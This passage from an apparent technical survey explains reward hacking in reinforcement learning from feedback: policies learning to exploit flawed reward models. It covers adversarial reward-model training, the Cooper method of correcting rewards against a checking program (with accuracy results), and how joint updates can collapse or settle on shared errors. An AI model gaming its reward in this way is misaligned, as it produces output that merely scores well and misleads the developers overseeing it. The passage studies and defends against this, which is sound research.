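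The procedure took 672 processor-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar to one another. The search also can't find answers that both reward models overrate, so its failure to find exploits after two rounds doesn't show that none remain.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) applied several kinds of adversarial training to reward models, then used them to train Llama policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. These policies stayed closer to the reference model than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, and another language model preferred their answers. Staying closer is weak evidence on its own, because a reward model with smaller gaps between its scores would have the same effect. The preference is better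 evidence, though the judge was also a model.

### Anchoring the reward to known answers

In mathematics, a developer can often check an answer against a known solution. A simple program that does this rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many correct ones written in unusual formats. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested one such program and found that 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but that it accepted only 63% of the correct answers. A learned reward model is more flexible, but a policy can exploit it.

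Cooper uses the program to keep correcting the reward model during training. At each step:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each problem, and the reward model scores them with the reference answer in view.
2. The developer updates the policy to favor answers that scored above the group's average.
3. The developer picks an answer that the program marks as correct, and has an assistant model rewrite it so that it reaches a wrong result.
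4. The developer updates the reward model to score the correct version higher.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Checking program as the reward | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Although the fixed reward model was 89.4% accurate on a test of judging answers, training on it left both policies much worse than before. (The paper prints an average of 38.9% for the fixed reward model on Qwen, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.) On Qwen, the collapse began around step 120, as the training reward rose to nearly 1. Under Cooper, the reward stayed around 0.5, and the reward model's accuracy on the judging test stayed within half a percentage point throughout.

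Joint training clearly beat the fixed reward model, but it beat the checking program by only about half a point. Cooper requires reference answers and a good checking program, and a developer who has both gains little from the extra model. It is also unclear why the updates work so well. The wrong answers in the training pairs come from the assistant model, not the policy, so they may not resemble the exploits that caused the fixed reward to fail. Training the reward model on the same pairs in advance would show how much depends on updating it during the run.

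### What can still go wrong

Each of these methods updates the reward using a policy that is only partly trained. Suppose the gap in the two-answer example is 1 and β = 0.1, but the policy so far gives the favored answer only 60% of the time. Putting 0.6 into the sensitivity formula p(1 − p)/β gives 2.4, about 5,000 times the true value at the optimum. Training the policy for longer between updates reduces this error, but even one full run of policy training takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

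The policy also has to follow a reward that keeps changing. Alternating updates can cycle, as in other two-sided training, or cause sudden collapses. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier methods for online training on human feedback do well for a number of batches and then "tank". Lowering the learning rate can avoid this, but it reduced performance. A small change to the policy update, which the paper calls an affirmative nudge, prevented the collapse without reducing performance. Methods that updated the policy directly on preferences, without a reward model, performed worse.

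Stable training doesn't prove success, however, because the reward model and the policy can both favor the same wrong answer. For example, a reward model might score the policy's more frequent answer higher and widen the gap by 0.1 each round. If β = 0.1 and the policy starts by giving answer A 60% of the time, that share rises to 80%, 92% and 97% over three rounds, whether or not A is a good answer.

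Some methods update the reward model without new outside information. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model learns by self-supervision from groups of the current policy's answers, with no new human comparisons. This keeps its training data close to what the policy now writes, which addresses the distribution shift that makes a fixed reward model fail. But self-supervision can't reveal a mistake that the reward model makes consistently. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that joint adaptation may settle on a "newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking".

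New human judgments could break such an agreement, but most of the experiments above didn't collect any during training. *PARL*, Shen and colleagues and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* all used simulated choices. Adv-RM labeled its new pairs automatically, and Cooper relied on reference answers.

Another language model is an uncertain substitute for human judges. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the 70-billion-parameter reward model, people judged 83% of the attacks successful, while one large language model judged only 24% successful. A developer who relied on that language model would have thought the reward model much safer than it was. The language model may have made some of the same mistakes as the reward model.

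### How this differs from an outside attacker

Unlike someone defending an open model against fine-tuning, a developer in reward learning runs the inner optimization and so knows its data, its length and the value of β. The developer can also read the policy's answers at any point, ask people about suspicious ones and return to an earlier version. The policy in the inner problem is the model the company will release, so the developer doesn't have to rely on a simulated opponent that may differ from the real one.

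A weak inner search has the opposite effect in policy training from the one it has in adversarial training. Someone else can still find an attack that the adversarial search misses, whereas an exploit that the policy never learns doesn't appear in its answers, so stopping policy training early can protect against it. The flaw is still in the reward model, though, and the exploit may appear if the company uses that model to train the next policy or to choose among many answers.

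If the company's own training teaches the policy to exploit its reward, every user gets that policy without anyone having attacked it. Stripping the safeguards from a downloaded model, by contrast, takes a deliberate act, and the altered copy affects only the people who use it.
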